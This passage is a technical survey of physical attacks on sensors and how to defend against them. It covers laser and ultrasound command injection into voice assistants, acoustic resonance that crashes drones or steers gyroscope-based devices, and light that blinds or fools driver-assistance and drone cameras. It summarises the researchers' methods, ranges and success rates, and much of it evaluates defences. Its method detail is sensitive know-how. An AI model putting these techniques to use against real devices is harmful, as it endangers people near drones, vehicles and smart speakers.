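In 2020 Sugawara and others presented Light Commands, an attack that uses light instead of sound. They aimed a laser at a voice assistant's microphone and varied the laser's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The light moves the microphone's diaphragm, so the microphone produces the same kind of voltage as it would for a voice. This is a cross-field attack because a microphone is not built to measure light.

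The laser has by far the longest range of these attacks. Liu and colleagues put it at 110 metres, but note that the equipment is expensive and the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone. Light also passes through glass, so a laser may still work through a closed window that blocks ultrasound.

It does not depend on the squared term either. A comparison by Xia and colleagues lists its signal at below 6 kHz, in the range of speech, so the microphone has no ultrasonic carrier to convert. A defence that searches recordings for v(t)² would therefore probably miss it.

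### Searching the recording for traces

The cheapest defence for a manufacturer is a software update that recognises an attack from the recording. Zhang and colleagues found that commands recovered from ultrasound differ from normal recordings between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They trained a simple classifier on ten recordings, and it sorted the other 14 correctly. Only seven of those were attacks, and all were the phrase "Hey Siri" in synthetic voices. A detector that missed a third of all attacks would still catch all seven about one time in 17, so this result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work in real use.

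Roy and colleagues made a more serious attempt to detect these attacks, using the v(t)² term. Squaring a voice produces some energy below 50 Hz, where natural speech has almost none. Looking for that energy alone did not work, because fans and wind also produce it and an attacker can turn the power down. The researchers therefore checked whether the energy rose and fell with the voice, as it does in an attack but not with a fan. They combined this with a check for a shift in the waveform towards positive values, which the v(t)² term causes because a square is never negative.

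An attacker can add noise to hide the match with the voice, but the noise raises the energy below 50 Hz. Roy and colleagues tried about 4,000 such disguises. Overall, their detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. False alarms increased somewhat in very loud surroundings. Roy and colleagues had no proof that a cleverer disguise would fail. Five years later, Xia and colleagues wrote that a specially designed signal, such as their own, could evade existing software defences that use a single microphone.

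Xia and colleagues proposed their own detector. Their attack signal starts at 16 kHz, so some of the original near-ultrasound passes through the filter and is recorded with the recovered voice. The detector looks for this near-ultrasound, and it made no mistakes in simulation. The group could not test it on real assistants because they had no access to the software. The detector should also be much less useful against a carrier well above 20 kHz, since the filter would remove the sound it looks for.

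A device with several microphones can detect ultrasound by comparing the sound's strength at each one. EarArray, a defence from 2021, does this because ultrasound weakens faster than audible sound as it travels. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray detected 99.0% of inaudible commands and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. Before EarArray existed, Roy and colleagues built a similar defence and beat it by aiming two ultrasound beams from opposite sides, which evened out the difference between the microphones. The same method is an obvious one to try against EarArray.

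All of these detectors have practical problems. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) point out in *MetaGuardian* that microphones differ so much that a detector tuned on one model often fails on another, and that many smart speakers give outside developers no access to the audio. Liu and colleagues add that the assistant may have carried out the command before the alarm comes.

### Keeping the ultrasound out

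A filter in front of the amplifier would remove the ultrasound before the amplifier could distort it, but the amplifier is usually sealed inside the microphone chip. Ning, Wang and Tang say an external filter is impractical for everyday devices because it would need its own sound sensor and power supply.

It is also unclear whether such a filter would be enough. Xia and colleagues treat the amplifier as the source of the distortion, but in their 2017 experiments Zhang and colleagues measured the microphone's output before it reached the separate preamplifier and found the recovered tone already there. If the microphone itself does part of the conversion, an electronic filter after it cannot prevent that part.

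The iPhone 6 Plus resists these attacks because its amplifier has unusually low gain. Xia and colleagues played it an 18 kHz tone at increasing volume, and its output stayed proportional to the input up to 115 decibels. On an iPhone X, distortion began at 73 decibels. The low gain also makes the phone bad at picking up its owner's voice. When the group played "Hey Siri" at the level of a soft voice from 50 centimetres away, the 6 Plus responded 10% of the time and the iPhone X every time. An attacker can still overcome the protection with a loud enough speaker placed close enough.

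MetaGuardian, a microphone cover designed by Ning, Wang and Tang, stops the ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. It is a small 3D-printed attachment with no electronics or software, and tiny cavities inside it absorb sound close to their own resonant frequency. A single cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 of them. The designers placed the cavities a tenth of a millimetre apart so that they influence one another, and therefore needed only three, which fit in less than a cubic centimetre.

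In tests on nine devices, the cover stopped every attempt with three kinds of inaudible attack, as long as the attacker stayed within the distances that earlier studies had found effective. The material is opaque, so it also blocks lasers. The drawback is that somebody has to fit a piece of plastic, shaped to suit the device, over the microphone, and most smart speaker owners have never heard of the problem.

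The filter's designers aimed to let through about a fifth of the ultrasound, so a stronger attack might still succeed. If that figure refers to sound pressure, the recovered voice falls to about one twenty-fifth of its original strength, because it depends on the square of the pressure. An attacker who could raise the pressure fivefold would restore the original strength, but would risk leaking more audible sound.

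Liu and colleagues use the phone's own speaker to play an inaudible ultrasonic signal, computed to garble any ultrasonic command in the microphone but leave normal speech intelligible. It blocked more than 98% of attacks of three different types. Unlike a detector, it works before the assistant processes a command, and the assistant stays usable. The phone has to emit ultrasound all the time, but low power is enough because the speaker is so close to the microphone.

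### Checking who is speaking

Many assistants try to recognise their owner's voice, which should block a stranger's commands, audible or not. But in 2023 Xia and colleagues knew of no device that verifies the voice in the command as well as in the wake word. Checking every command would prevent guests from using a shared kitchen speaker.

Even the check on the wake word has never been very strict. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, then played it "Hey Siri" in 89 others, and 35 of them activated it. An attacker with recordings of the owner can clone the owner's voice instead of guessing. The cloning program that Liu and colleagues used in 2025 needs about five seconds of the victim's speech.

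## Sound that disturbs motion sensors and camera stabilisers

Unlike microphones, accelerometers and gyroscopes are not meant to respond to sound, but both contain a moving part, and sound can move it.

### Why sound looks like movement

A motion sensor uses the change in capacitance (the ability to store charge) between a spring-mounted mass and the fixed plates beside it to work out how far the mass has moved. The mass has a resonant frequency, at which small pushes build up into a large movement, as they do on a child's swing. Pushes at other frequencies mostly cancel out. A sound wave is a series of small pushes, so sound at the resonant frequency makes the mass swing so far that the chip registers violent shaking, while sound at most other pitches hardly moves it. Most accelerometers resonate at a few kilohertz. Gyroscopes usually resonate above 19 kHz, because manufacturers try to keep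 the resonance out of the range of everyday noise.

The false movement that sound creates in a sensor's output adds to the real movement. Trippel and colleagues tested this by shaking an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a 2.9 kHz tone at it, and the output was the sum of the two vibrations.

A vibration of several thousand cycles a second does not look much like a tilt or a turn until aliasing slows it down. Motion sensors often take only tens or hundreds of samples a second. If the sound has frequency f and the converter takes fs samples a second, the stored readings show a wave of frequency

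|f − k·fs|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Take a sensor that samples 200 times a second. A vibration of 5,001 Hz gives |5,001 − 25·200| = 1 Hz, a slow sway. At exactly 5,000 Hz the result is zero. Every sample then catches the wave at the same point of its cycle, and the sensor reports a constant push. The push is strongest if that point is a crest and disappears if the wave is just crossing zero.

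Saturation can also cause a constant error in the sensor's reading. If the vibration is too strong for the amplifier, and the amplifier cuts off the peaks on one side more than on the other, the average of the signal is no longer zero. The low-pass filter then removes the vibration but lets the false average through. An attacker who uses this fault does not need to know the sampling rate.

### Crashing a drone

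In 2015, Son and colleagues tested 15 models of gyroscope by playing sound at around 90 decibels, about as loud as a hand drill, from a small speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven models resonated, and their readings fluctuated up to 31 times as much as they did in silence. The true number may be higher, because the data sheets for five of the other eight list resonant frequencies that the group could not find, and some of these may lie above 30 kHz, the highest frequency tested.

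The group then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a speaker on each, 10 centimetres above the chip. One drone crashed in all 20 trials. In a flight that the group recorded in detail, that drone had risen to about a metre when the sound began. The motor commands then jumped between their highest and lowest permitted values, and the drone dropped at once. It could not climb again until the sound stopped.

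The other drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only on the axis that measures heading, which the drone also measured with a magnetometer, an electronic compass.

An attacker can rarely mount a speaker on the victim's drone, so the range of the attack matters. The vulnerable drone crashed at sound levels down to about 108.5 decibels, which gives the speaker from the experiment a range of 17 centimetres. Son and colleagues also calculated a range of 37.58 metres for a loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at one metre, but they did not test it. The calculation accounts only for the spreading of sound with distance, not for absorption by the air. The attacker would also have to keep the beam on a moving drone.

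### Choosing what an accelerometer reports

Noise is enough to crash a drone, and in 2017 Trippel and colleagues investigated whether sound could also make a sensor give readings chosen by the attacker. They tested two units of each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, playing tones at about 110 decibels from 10 centimetres away. Fifteen models gave fluctuating readings because their filters let the vibration through to the converter. Thirteen gave a constant false reading because their amplifiers saturated. Many models had both faults, and 17 had at least one.

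The three models that did not react were all automotive sensors from one manufacturer, Murata. Its two other automotive models reported false accelerations of at most 0.15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. But another company's model, whose typical uses include car alarms and hill-start assistance, reported up to 1.3 g.

The researchers showed they could control the sensor's output by varying the tone so that a graph of the output spelled "WALNUT". With aliasing, they could maintain control for only one or two seconds on digital chips, whose sampling was slightly irregular, and for tens of seconds with more accurate converters. They could maintain it indefinitely by using the amplifier fault.

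These were bare chips on a bench, and a casing can make a large difference. Trippel and colleagues found the same model of accelerometer in two Samsung phones. The resonant frequency was nearly the same in both, but the false reading reached 2 g in one and only 0.4 g in the other.

The more sensitive phone's own speaker could disturb its motion sensor. The researchers ran an app that steers a toy car according to the phone's tilt, and played a specially made sound file through the speaker. The car drove forwards, stopped and reversed while the phone stayed still. Producing false steps on the Fitbit took less skill, because plain fluctuating noise created a signal similar enough to walking. Forty minutes of this noise also earned 21 points in a rewards scheme, which the researchers did not claim.

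### Steering a device

A constant false reading is hard to maintain because the converter's clock drifts, and aliasing multiplies the drift by k, the number of sound cycles per sample. If a gyroscope takes 200 samples a second and the sound is at 20,000 Hz, k is 100, so a drift of 0.01 samples a second makes the reading oscillate at 1 Hz. The gyroscope then registers equal turns to the left and right, and the device's estimated heading keeps returning to where it started.

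*Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to make the sway add up to a turn. The first is to play the sound loudly while the false rotation goes in the desired direction and quietly while it goes the other way. If the peak speed of the false rotation is A and the sound is off for half of each cycle, the average speed is A/π, or about 32% of the peak. The second is to switch between two frequencies, one just below a multiple of the sampling rate and one just above it. Each switch makes the aliased wave run backwards, so switching just before the wave enters the unwanted half of its cycle keeps the false rotation in the desired direction. The average speed is then 2A/π, or about 64% of the peak.

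In practice, the first method reached 15% of the peak on an iPhone 5, and the second reached 58% on an iPhone 7. The iPhone 5 lay still half a metre from the speaker but recorded nearly three full turns in 25 seconds. An attacker cannot normally see these readings, but can watch how the device moves and adjust the sound.

Tu and colleagues tried this on 25 devices. Sound affected 23 of them. They could steer 17, had slight control over two more, and could only disrupt the other four. Some of the results were:

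| Device | Greatest distance for any effect | What the sound did |
|---|---|---|
| Mitu self-balancing robot | 7.8 m | Made it speed up in a chosen direction |
| Two self-balancing scooters | 2.9 m and 2.5 m | Set the direction and speed of the motor |
| Electric screwdriver | 2.6 m | Set the direction and speed of the motor |
| Oculus Rift virtual reality headset | 2.4 m | Turned the wearer's view |
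| DJI Osmo camera stabiliser | 1.2 m | Turned the camera |
| MiP self-balancing robot | 1.2 m | Made it stop working and fall over |
| Soldering iron | 1.1 m | Woke it from sleep mode, so that it heated up |
| Handle that steadies trembling hands | 0.1 m | Drove its motor to one side, making it unusable |

Control worked only at about half of these distances with the volume method and a third with the frequency method, so even the Mitu robot could be steered from no more than about four metres away. The researchers also tested the scooters with their wheels lifted off the ground. They point out that a rider's own movements could counter the attack, and that an attacker adjusting the sound by hand would find it hard to follow a moving target.

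The effect lasts longer in devices that have no way to correct it. The screwdriver has none, so it kept turning at the false setting after the sound stopped. The camera stabilisers also sense the direction of gravity, which gradually reduced the false tilt and limited how far it could grow.

The group also wrote an Android app that made the adjustments automatically. It read the phone's gyroscope, which apps on both Android and iOS could do without permission at the time, and played ultrasound through the phone's own speaker. The direction shown in Google Maps turned by more than a full circle in 32 seconds, and then back again. The attacker doesn't need to be near the phone, but the victim has to install the app.

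### Why resonance does not always crash a drone

None of the 25 devices was a drone. Jeong and colleagues returned to drones in 2023 and found that resonance alone was usually not enough to bring one down. To avoid breaking real drones, they fed false motion readings into a flight simulator. The simulated drone usually kept hovering when the simulation ran entirely in software, but it crashed every time when the same flight software ran on a real control board connected to the simulator.

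A 5,100 Hz tone sampled 250 times a second appears as a 100 Hz vibration. The software version survived because it filtered out everything above 30 Hz, and its control loop responded only to changes slower than about 5 Hz. To disturb the drone, the attacker would have needed a tone that aliased into that narrow band.

On the real board, the samples did not arrive at regular intervals. The average interval was 4 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 457 microseconds (millionths of a second). This variation is negligible for ordinary flying, but a 5,100 Hz wave completes a cycle in 196 microseconds, so each sample measured the wave at a practically random point. The single-frequency 100 Hz vibration became noise spread from 0 to 125 Hz, and the filter could not remove the part below 30 Hz.

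Irregular sampling therefore helps an attacker who only wants to crash a drone, since almost any tone near the resonance will do. It should hinder one who wants to steer the drone, because steering depends on predictable timing. The crash that Jeong and colleagues describe in most detail used a false rotation of about 230 degrees a second, which is more than the 144 degrees a second reached by the most sensitive of the six gyroscopes they measured.

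### Blurring the picture from a camera that is standing still

Many cameras have a stabiliser, which uses motion sensors to detect shaking and moves the lens or the image sensor the opposite way. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that sound can disrupt computer vision through this stabiliser. The sound makes the motion sensor register a movement that has not happened. The stabiliser corrects for it during the exposure, which blurs the picture even when the camera is still.

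The blur can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, or find one that is not there. Making it miss an object should be fairly easy, because blur destroys the edges and textures that the detector relies on. Making it find a particular object should be harder, because the smeared background has to resemble that object by luck or careful design. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Poltergeist has a success rate of nearly 100% at making popular detectors fail to classify objects.

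Their own experiments tested whether sound could disturb a camera with no stabiliser. They used an office webcam whose light autofocus lens can move slightly, which is probably why it responds to vibration. The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, for three seconds at a time, while a speaker played tones of up to 200 Hz. They then ran YOLO11, a recent object detector, on the recordings. In two bands, 20 to 30 Hz and 155 to 180 Hz, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%, and the detector's average confidence fell by more than 7%. In individual pictures, it missed bowls and a cup, and mistook part of a road for a person.

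This effect is much weaker than Poltergeist's, and the measure makes it hard to interpret. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that the detector misses completely is not counted, so it does not lower the rate.

The group chose low frequencies because they bend around obstacles and fade less in air than ultrasound does. But they bolted the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the vibration could reach it through the mounting, and they did not test the attack from a distance. It is still unknown whether a speaker across the street could shake a car's camera this way.

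### Parking sensors

Ultrasonic parking sensors are a much simpler target because they are built to receive ultrasound. Like a LiDAR, the sensor times the echo of its own pulse. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo after 5.8 milliseconds means the obstacle is one metre away.

An attacker can jam the sensor by playing ultrasound of the right frequency loudly enough to drown out the echo. Xiao and colleagues give this as a standard example of denial of service. If the car's software treats a missing echo as a fault, it can warn the driver, but if it treats it as open space, the car may keep moving towards a wall.

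Spoofing requires a pulse that arrives at the right moment. In the example above, a false echo after 2.9 milliseconds would make an obstacle appear half a metre away. Making a real obstacle seem further away is harder because the attacker must also suppress the true echo.

According to Trippel and colleagues, Chen Yan and others used ultrasonic and electromagnetic interference against several parts of a Tesla's Autopilot system in 2016 and caused safety-critical malfunctions. False readings from parking sensors can do only limited damage, because the sensors matter mainly at walking pace and over a few metres.

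### Which of these sounds people would hear

Most attacks on accelerometers are easy to hear. Nearly all the resonances that Trippel and colleagues found lie between 2 and 11 kHz, and anyone nearby would notice a steady tone in that range at 110 decibels. An attacker might hide the tone in music or play it quietly from a speaker inside the device. The drone that Son and colleagues crashed also had an audible resonance, at about 8 kHz.

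All 17 devices that Tu and colleagues could steer had gyroscopes that resonated at 19 kHz or higher. The researchers say most adults cannot hear even the lowest of these frequencies. That is doubtful at high volume, because everyone in the restaurant test described earlier heard rodent repellents at around 20 kHz.

Attacks that work from further away also seem harder to keep silent. Only four devices reacted from more than five metres away, and all four resonated between 19 and 21 kHz, where some people could hear a strong tone. No device that resonated above 23 kHz reacted from further than 2.9 metres.

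People hear poorly at 20 to 30 Hz, but they can easily hear the other band that disturbed the webcam, around 155 to 180 Hz, as a low hum.

### Keeping the sound out

Damping the sound protects against both attacks that crash a device and those that steer it. Tu and colleagues cite tests on seven gyroscopes in which 12 millimetres of fine metallic cloth cut the false signal by 65%, and by 90% at best. Son and colleagues placed paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam between the speaker and a gyroscope. All four worked about equally well, but they left between 16% and 60% of the sound's effect, depending on the axis. Padding also takes up space and traps heat, which is a problem in a small drone.

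An ordinary casing does not reliably protect a sensor from sound. In 2018 Tu and colleagues disturbed an iPhone 5S with sound from 5.6 metres away, although Son and colleagues had expected in 2015 that its compact construction would keep it safe.

Better analogue parts would address the cause. Most of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues examined sampled fewer than 1,500 times a second, so their filters should have removed everything above 750 Hz. Most of the resonances were above 2,500 Hz, far enough away for a well-designed filter to remove them. The amplifier would also need a wider range, or a filter in front of it, so that it does not saturate. These changes cost money and take up chip space, and they do not protect sensors already in use.

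In software-only simulations by Jeong and colleagues, a digital filter removed most of the aliased signals and failed only once the sampling became irregular. These results show that Tu and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that a digital filter does not help because aliasing has already turned the fast vibration into a slow one by the time the signal reaches the filter.

For existing devices, Trippel and colleagues proposed randomised sampling. The converter waits a short random time before each sample, and the software averages several samples. The false vibration is then positive about as often as negative, so it largely cancels out. Another version takes samples in pairs, half a resonance cycle apart, so that the two errors cancel exactly: cos(x) + cos(x + π) = 0. Both versions weakened a false signal on two analogue accelerometers. Neither works if the amplifier has saturated,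 and both require software that can control the converter's timing.

Jeong and colleagues object that random sampling makes drones easier to crash, because it deliberately introduces the same irregularity that spread the noise in their simulator. Tu and colleagues suggest continually changing the sampling rate instead, but this probably has the same drawback. Random timing is therefore better suited to devices for which a steady false turn is the main danger, such as phones used for navigation, than to drones, which fall when their readings become noisy.

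A second sensor that works on a different principle can reveal or outweigh a false reading, as the magnetometer did on the drone that stayed in the air. But an attacker with enough equipment might disturb several sensors at once. For that case, Jeong and colleagues built UnRocker, a neural network that removes the noise from the disturbed sensors' readings without needing an unaffected sensor for comparison. It is meant to let the drone finish its flight, whereas earlier defences only raised an alarm or kept the drone stable for a few seconds.

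## Bright light that blinds cameras

A lamp shining into a camera's lens can prevent a detector from finding an object in plain view. The lamp adds so much light that the sensor no longer registers the difference between light and dark surfaces, which the detector needs to find anything.

### How bright light removes contrast

Each pixel of a camera chip is a patch of silicon in which light knocks electrons loose. The pixel collects these electrons during the exposure, and a converter then turns the stored charge into a number. A pixel can hold only so much charge, and the converter has a maximum output, often 4,095. The pixel is saturated once it reaches either limit.

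Suppose a dark coat reads 500 and the road behind it reads 1,000. If stray light adds 5,000 to both, they should read 5,500 and 6,000, but both read 4,095 because that is the sensor's maximum. Software cannot recover the coat from the image because the two numbers are now identical.

Automatic exposure is meant to prevent this. If the camera cuts the exposure to a fifth, the two surfaces register as 1,100 and 1,200. The coat is visible again, but the difference is 100 instead of 500, so noise hides it more easily. The shorter exposure also darkens parts of the picture that the stray light never reached, where a coat and road drop from 500 and 1,000 to 100 and 200. Petit and colleagues point out that headlights at night can hide road signs, road edges and pedestrians in this way.

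The light also spreads inside the camera. It bends at the edge of the lens opening, scatters off the glass, and bounces between the lens elements, which causes the streaks and coloured spots known as lens flare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, shone a green laser into two cameras of about 4.2 million pixels each. At a billionth of a watt per square centimetre, the laser saturated 10 to 30 pixels. At a thousand times that strength, it saturated about 1,000. Saturating almost the whole picture took 12 to 15 thousandths of a watt per square centimetre. Over this range, the saturated area grew roughly as the laser's power raised to 0.66 in one camera and 0.73 in the other, so ten times the power saturated only about five times the area. Blinding a whole camera therefore takes much more power than putting a bright spot in its picture.

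### Blinding a driver-assistance camera

In 2015, Petit and colleagues tested the MobilEye C2-270, a camera behind the windscreen that warns drivers about pedestrians, lane departures and vehicles ahead but does not steer or brake. They shone a red laser pointer, a white LED lamp, an ultraviolet lamp with a visible glow, and two infrared lamps at it. The lamps stood 50 to 200 centimetres from the camera, in darkness and in ordinary room light.

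The laser worked best and hid the test pattern behind it. In the dark, the white lamp also changed the picture greatly, even from two metres. In a lit room it had little effect beyond 50 centimetres to a metre, because the camera had already reduced its sensitivity.

The group also measured how long the automatic controls took to adapt after a light came on suddenly. With the white lamp, this took between 0.37 and 1.67 seconds. A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in 1.67 seconds. The infrared lamps gave figures of up to six seconds, but these may depend more on the experiment than on the camera. In the one test the paper describes in detail, the lamp was on for about five of the 5.3 seconds counted, and the picture recovered 0.3 seconds after the lamp went off.

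Petit and colleagues list the laser's blinding time as infinite. They probably mean that the camera's controls never adapted while the beam was on, not that the camera was broken, since they elsewhere describe the laser as a way to blind a camera temporarily.

In a final test, the camera was pointed at dashboard footage on a tablet while a simulator supplied a speed of 130 kilometres an hour. With the laser on, the camera failed at its main function and no longer reported the vehicle ahead. All the equipment was stationary in a laboratory, however, and hitting the camera of a moving car would be difficult because the beam was about 1.5 millimetres wide and the lens about 5. The group recommends using several cameras with overlapping views because one laser pointer, with its narrow beam, can reach only one of them at a time.

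### Dazzle and permanent damage

Dazzle stops when the light stops, but a strong enough laser can permanently destroy pixels. Wang and colleagues write that damage requires a power density several orders of magnitude higher than dazzle does, and often a high-power laser with short pulses. Their cameras showed no damage even when glare covered nearly the entire picture.

Ritt (2023), in *Laser Safety*, calculates exposure limits for cameras similar to those that protect human eyes. When the camera is far enough away that the beam covers the whole lens, the strongest safe beam is

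E_limit = 16·λ²·f²·E_dam / (π²·T·D⁴)

where λ is the light's wavelength, f the focal length of the lens, D the width of its opening, T the share of light that the lens lets through, and E_dam the intensity that damages the chip. The fourth power makes the opening matter most. A lens twice as wide gathers four times as much light and focuses it onto a quarter of the area, so a beam one sixteenth as strong can damage the chip.

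Ritt found that a camera can be safe close to a laser and at risk further away, whereas safety rules for the eye assume that the danger zone begins at the laser itself. Near the laser, the beam passes through only the middle of the lens, which focuses a narrow beam onto a larger spot than a wide one. As the beam widens with distance, it fills more of the lens, and the spot becomes smaller and more intense. Further still, the beam is too spread out to harm the camera.

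Filters only partly protect cameras from lasers. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* notes that an ordinary laser filter blocks only particular wavelengths, but lasers are sold in nearly every visible colour. A filter that blocked all of them would also block the visible light the camera needs to form an image.

### Lens flare that looks like an obstacle

Bright light can also produce a false object. Many drones judge distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in nearly the same place. If b is the distance between the lenses, f their focal length, and x_left and x_right the object's positions in the two pictures, then its distance is

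z = f·b / (x_left − x_right)

This works only if the software has matched the same object in both pictures. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) aimed one projector at each lens, so that a different light was brighter in each picture and the software matched the two bright spots as one object. If the lenses are a distance b apart and the lights are a distance d apart and z away, the false object appears at z·b/(b + d). With lenses 12 centimetres apart and lights one metre apart, lights four metres away look like an obstacle at 0.43 metres.

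The same trick works with lens flare. Modern lenses have coatings that suppress most reflections, but a strong white light still leaves a green spot opposite the light, across the centre of the picture. The software can match the green spots from the two lenses and report an obstacle there.

On a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone, these methods gave false distances from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. But the drone reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 metres, and from 14 and 15 metres away the lights produced only false distances of 10.5 metres or more. The false distance could also be controlled only roughly. At night, the formula for the crossed beams predicted the drone's readings well. The formula for the green spots matched only up to three metres. Beyond that, it predicted a reading of one metre or less, but the drone reported an obstacle more than 10 metres away.

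The attack still affected real flights. The drone stopped in mid-air while its pilot was pushing it forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. In a mode that follows a moving person and steers around obstacles, it drifted off its path. In these tests it flew at one metre a second, two to three metres above the ground. Zhou and colleagues write that the attack can fail at greater speeds or heights. It can also fail in daylight brighter than 4,000 lux, roughly the level on an overcast day, because the camera then shortens its exposure and the false features fade.

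They also tried a stereo camera that checks its distances with a projected infrared pattern, and the false obstacle remained. They think the projectors washed out the pattern. This camera is a weak test of sensor fusion, because both of its methods depend on light reaching the same small device. They did not test the attack against a vehicle that also had LiDAR or radar, and they expect it could fail there.

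### Pulsed light that darkens the picture

A single exposure often cannot capture both a bright sky and a dark doorway. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a method called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The shorter exposures keep detail in the bright areas, and the longer ones keep detail in the shadows. Merging works properly only if the lighting stays the same across the exposures.

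*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FLASH, which breaks that assumption with a rapidly pulsing lamp. The pulses fall unevenly across the exposures, so the camera merges pictures that appear to show differently lit scenes. The attacker does not have to synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera or know how the camera's software works.

One common way to merge exposures is to divide each pixel value I by its exposure time t and take a weighted average:

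estimated brightness = Σ w·(I/t) / Σ w

If three exposures have equal weights w and a surface has a true brightness of 100, a pulse that adds 600 during the long exposure produces estimates of 100, 100 and 700, which average 300. The software may then darken the whole picture as if the scene were that bright. If the pulse instead saturates the long exposure, the software discards it and keeps only the short exposures, which are nearly black in the shadows. Either way, adding light can make the picture darker. This is the group's explanation, which they could not check inside commercial cameras because the processing is secret.

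They tested eight camera platforms. Seven stood indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away and pointed straight at them. Each camera faced the pulsed light and two controls: a steady light of the same measured brightness and a lamp flashing at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames at least 80% darker under FLASH than under each control.

| Camera | Darker than under steady light | Darker than under random flashing | Main effect |
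|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture went dark intermittently |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture went dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter than under steady light, with some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Picture became brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light |
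| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Lost contrast in parts of the picture |

The comparison makes the darkening look more dramatic than it would to someone watching the video. In one set of Wyze recordings, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady light, 81.5 with random flashing and 9.0 with FLASH. The picture was therefore far darker with FLASH than under the other lamps, but only a little darker than with no lamp.

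The Wyze camera's behaviour is better evidence that the timing matters. The camera switches on a spotlight or infrared lamp when it detects that a scene is too dark. It did this in all 10 trials with FLASH, even though a bright lamp was shining straight into the lens. It did not do so in any of the 10 trials with steady light or the 10 with random flashing.

It is less certain that HDR merging is the cause. The HQ Camera was not using HDR, yet more than a quarter of its frames were at least 50% darker than under either control. Its rate of extreme darkening was also close to that of the Camera Module 3. The evidence for HDR therefore comes mainly from the iPhone and the Wyze, and nobody outside the companies that make them can inspect how they merge exposures.

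The effect is also weaker in brighter surroundings. On the iPhone, FLASH changed the median brightness by about 60 units in a completely dark room, but by only about 6 units in dim indoor lighting (27 lux). In simulations with a stronger lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below about 8% in daylight.

The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked outdoors with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. The screen showed a green path when the view was clear, and a red, blocked path when a traffic cone, sign or pedestrian was in front and the lamp was off. It showed neither path under FLASH. The area around the cone was at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by as much as 90.8%. The pedestrian and the speed-limit sign became brighter,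 but part of the road was hidden by glare and a dark horizontal band, which flickering light leaves when a camera reads its rows in turn.

Domeke and colleagues observed a missing path on a screen, not a crash, and do not say which part of OpenPilot failed. They also did not compare pulsed light with steady light in this test. Any strong lamp three metres from the lens might have removed the path, so the result is evidence that bright light disturbs the system, but not that pulsed light disturbs it more than steady light does.

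The proposed defence checks the exposures before merging them and leaves out any that are much brighter or darker than the camera's recent pictures would suggest. In 756 simulated cases, it caught every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones. The typical error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

Those figures come from an easy version of the problem. The scenes were all simulated at night, each had three exposures, and only the longest was ever corrupted. An attacker might spoil two exposures, and a real change such as oncoming headlights might make the software discard a good exposure. The prototype also added about a tenth of a second per picture, which is too slow for driving, though its code was not optimised. Randomly shifting the time of each exposure might also help, but the group did not test this.

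### Emergency lights, with no attacker

Some lights can blind a camera even when there is no attacker. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists sun glare among ordinary sensor faults. Flashing emergency lights can also blind a camera, and they are more worrying because people are likely to be standing in the road near them.

Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit 16 parked emergency vehicles. These crashes led Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, to examine how flashing lights affect object detectors. They used the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a Tesla Model 3, to film a car with emergency lights on its roof, then ran the footage through four widely used detectors.

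A detector reports an object only if its confidence is above a chosen threshold. In an extreme case, a detector's confidence that it had found the car was 0.98 in a frame from the Tesla's camera with the lights off and 0.03 in another with the lights on. In a test with red and blue lights, one detector's confidence fell below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames, while a set of plain blue lights hardly affected it. Lowering the threshold would recover many of the missed cars, but the system would also brake for more things that are not there.

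In one recording, the detector's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate at which the lights flashed, so a missed car would probably reappear within a second. The tracker described earlier is supposed to keep track of the car during such gaps, but three common tracking programs failed to. The problem was worse in the dark. In a test at five metres, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

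These findings do not establish what caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues used Tesla's camera but not its detection software, and some of the cars also had radar. On the project page for an earlier version of the work, which called the effect EpileptiCar, Feldman, Shams and colleagues write "We do not know" about whether it caused the crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated for three years and concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, according to a WIRED article reproduced in Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. The regulator also said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to emergency lights.

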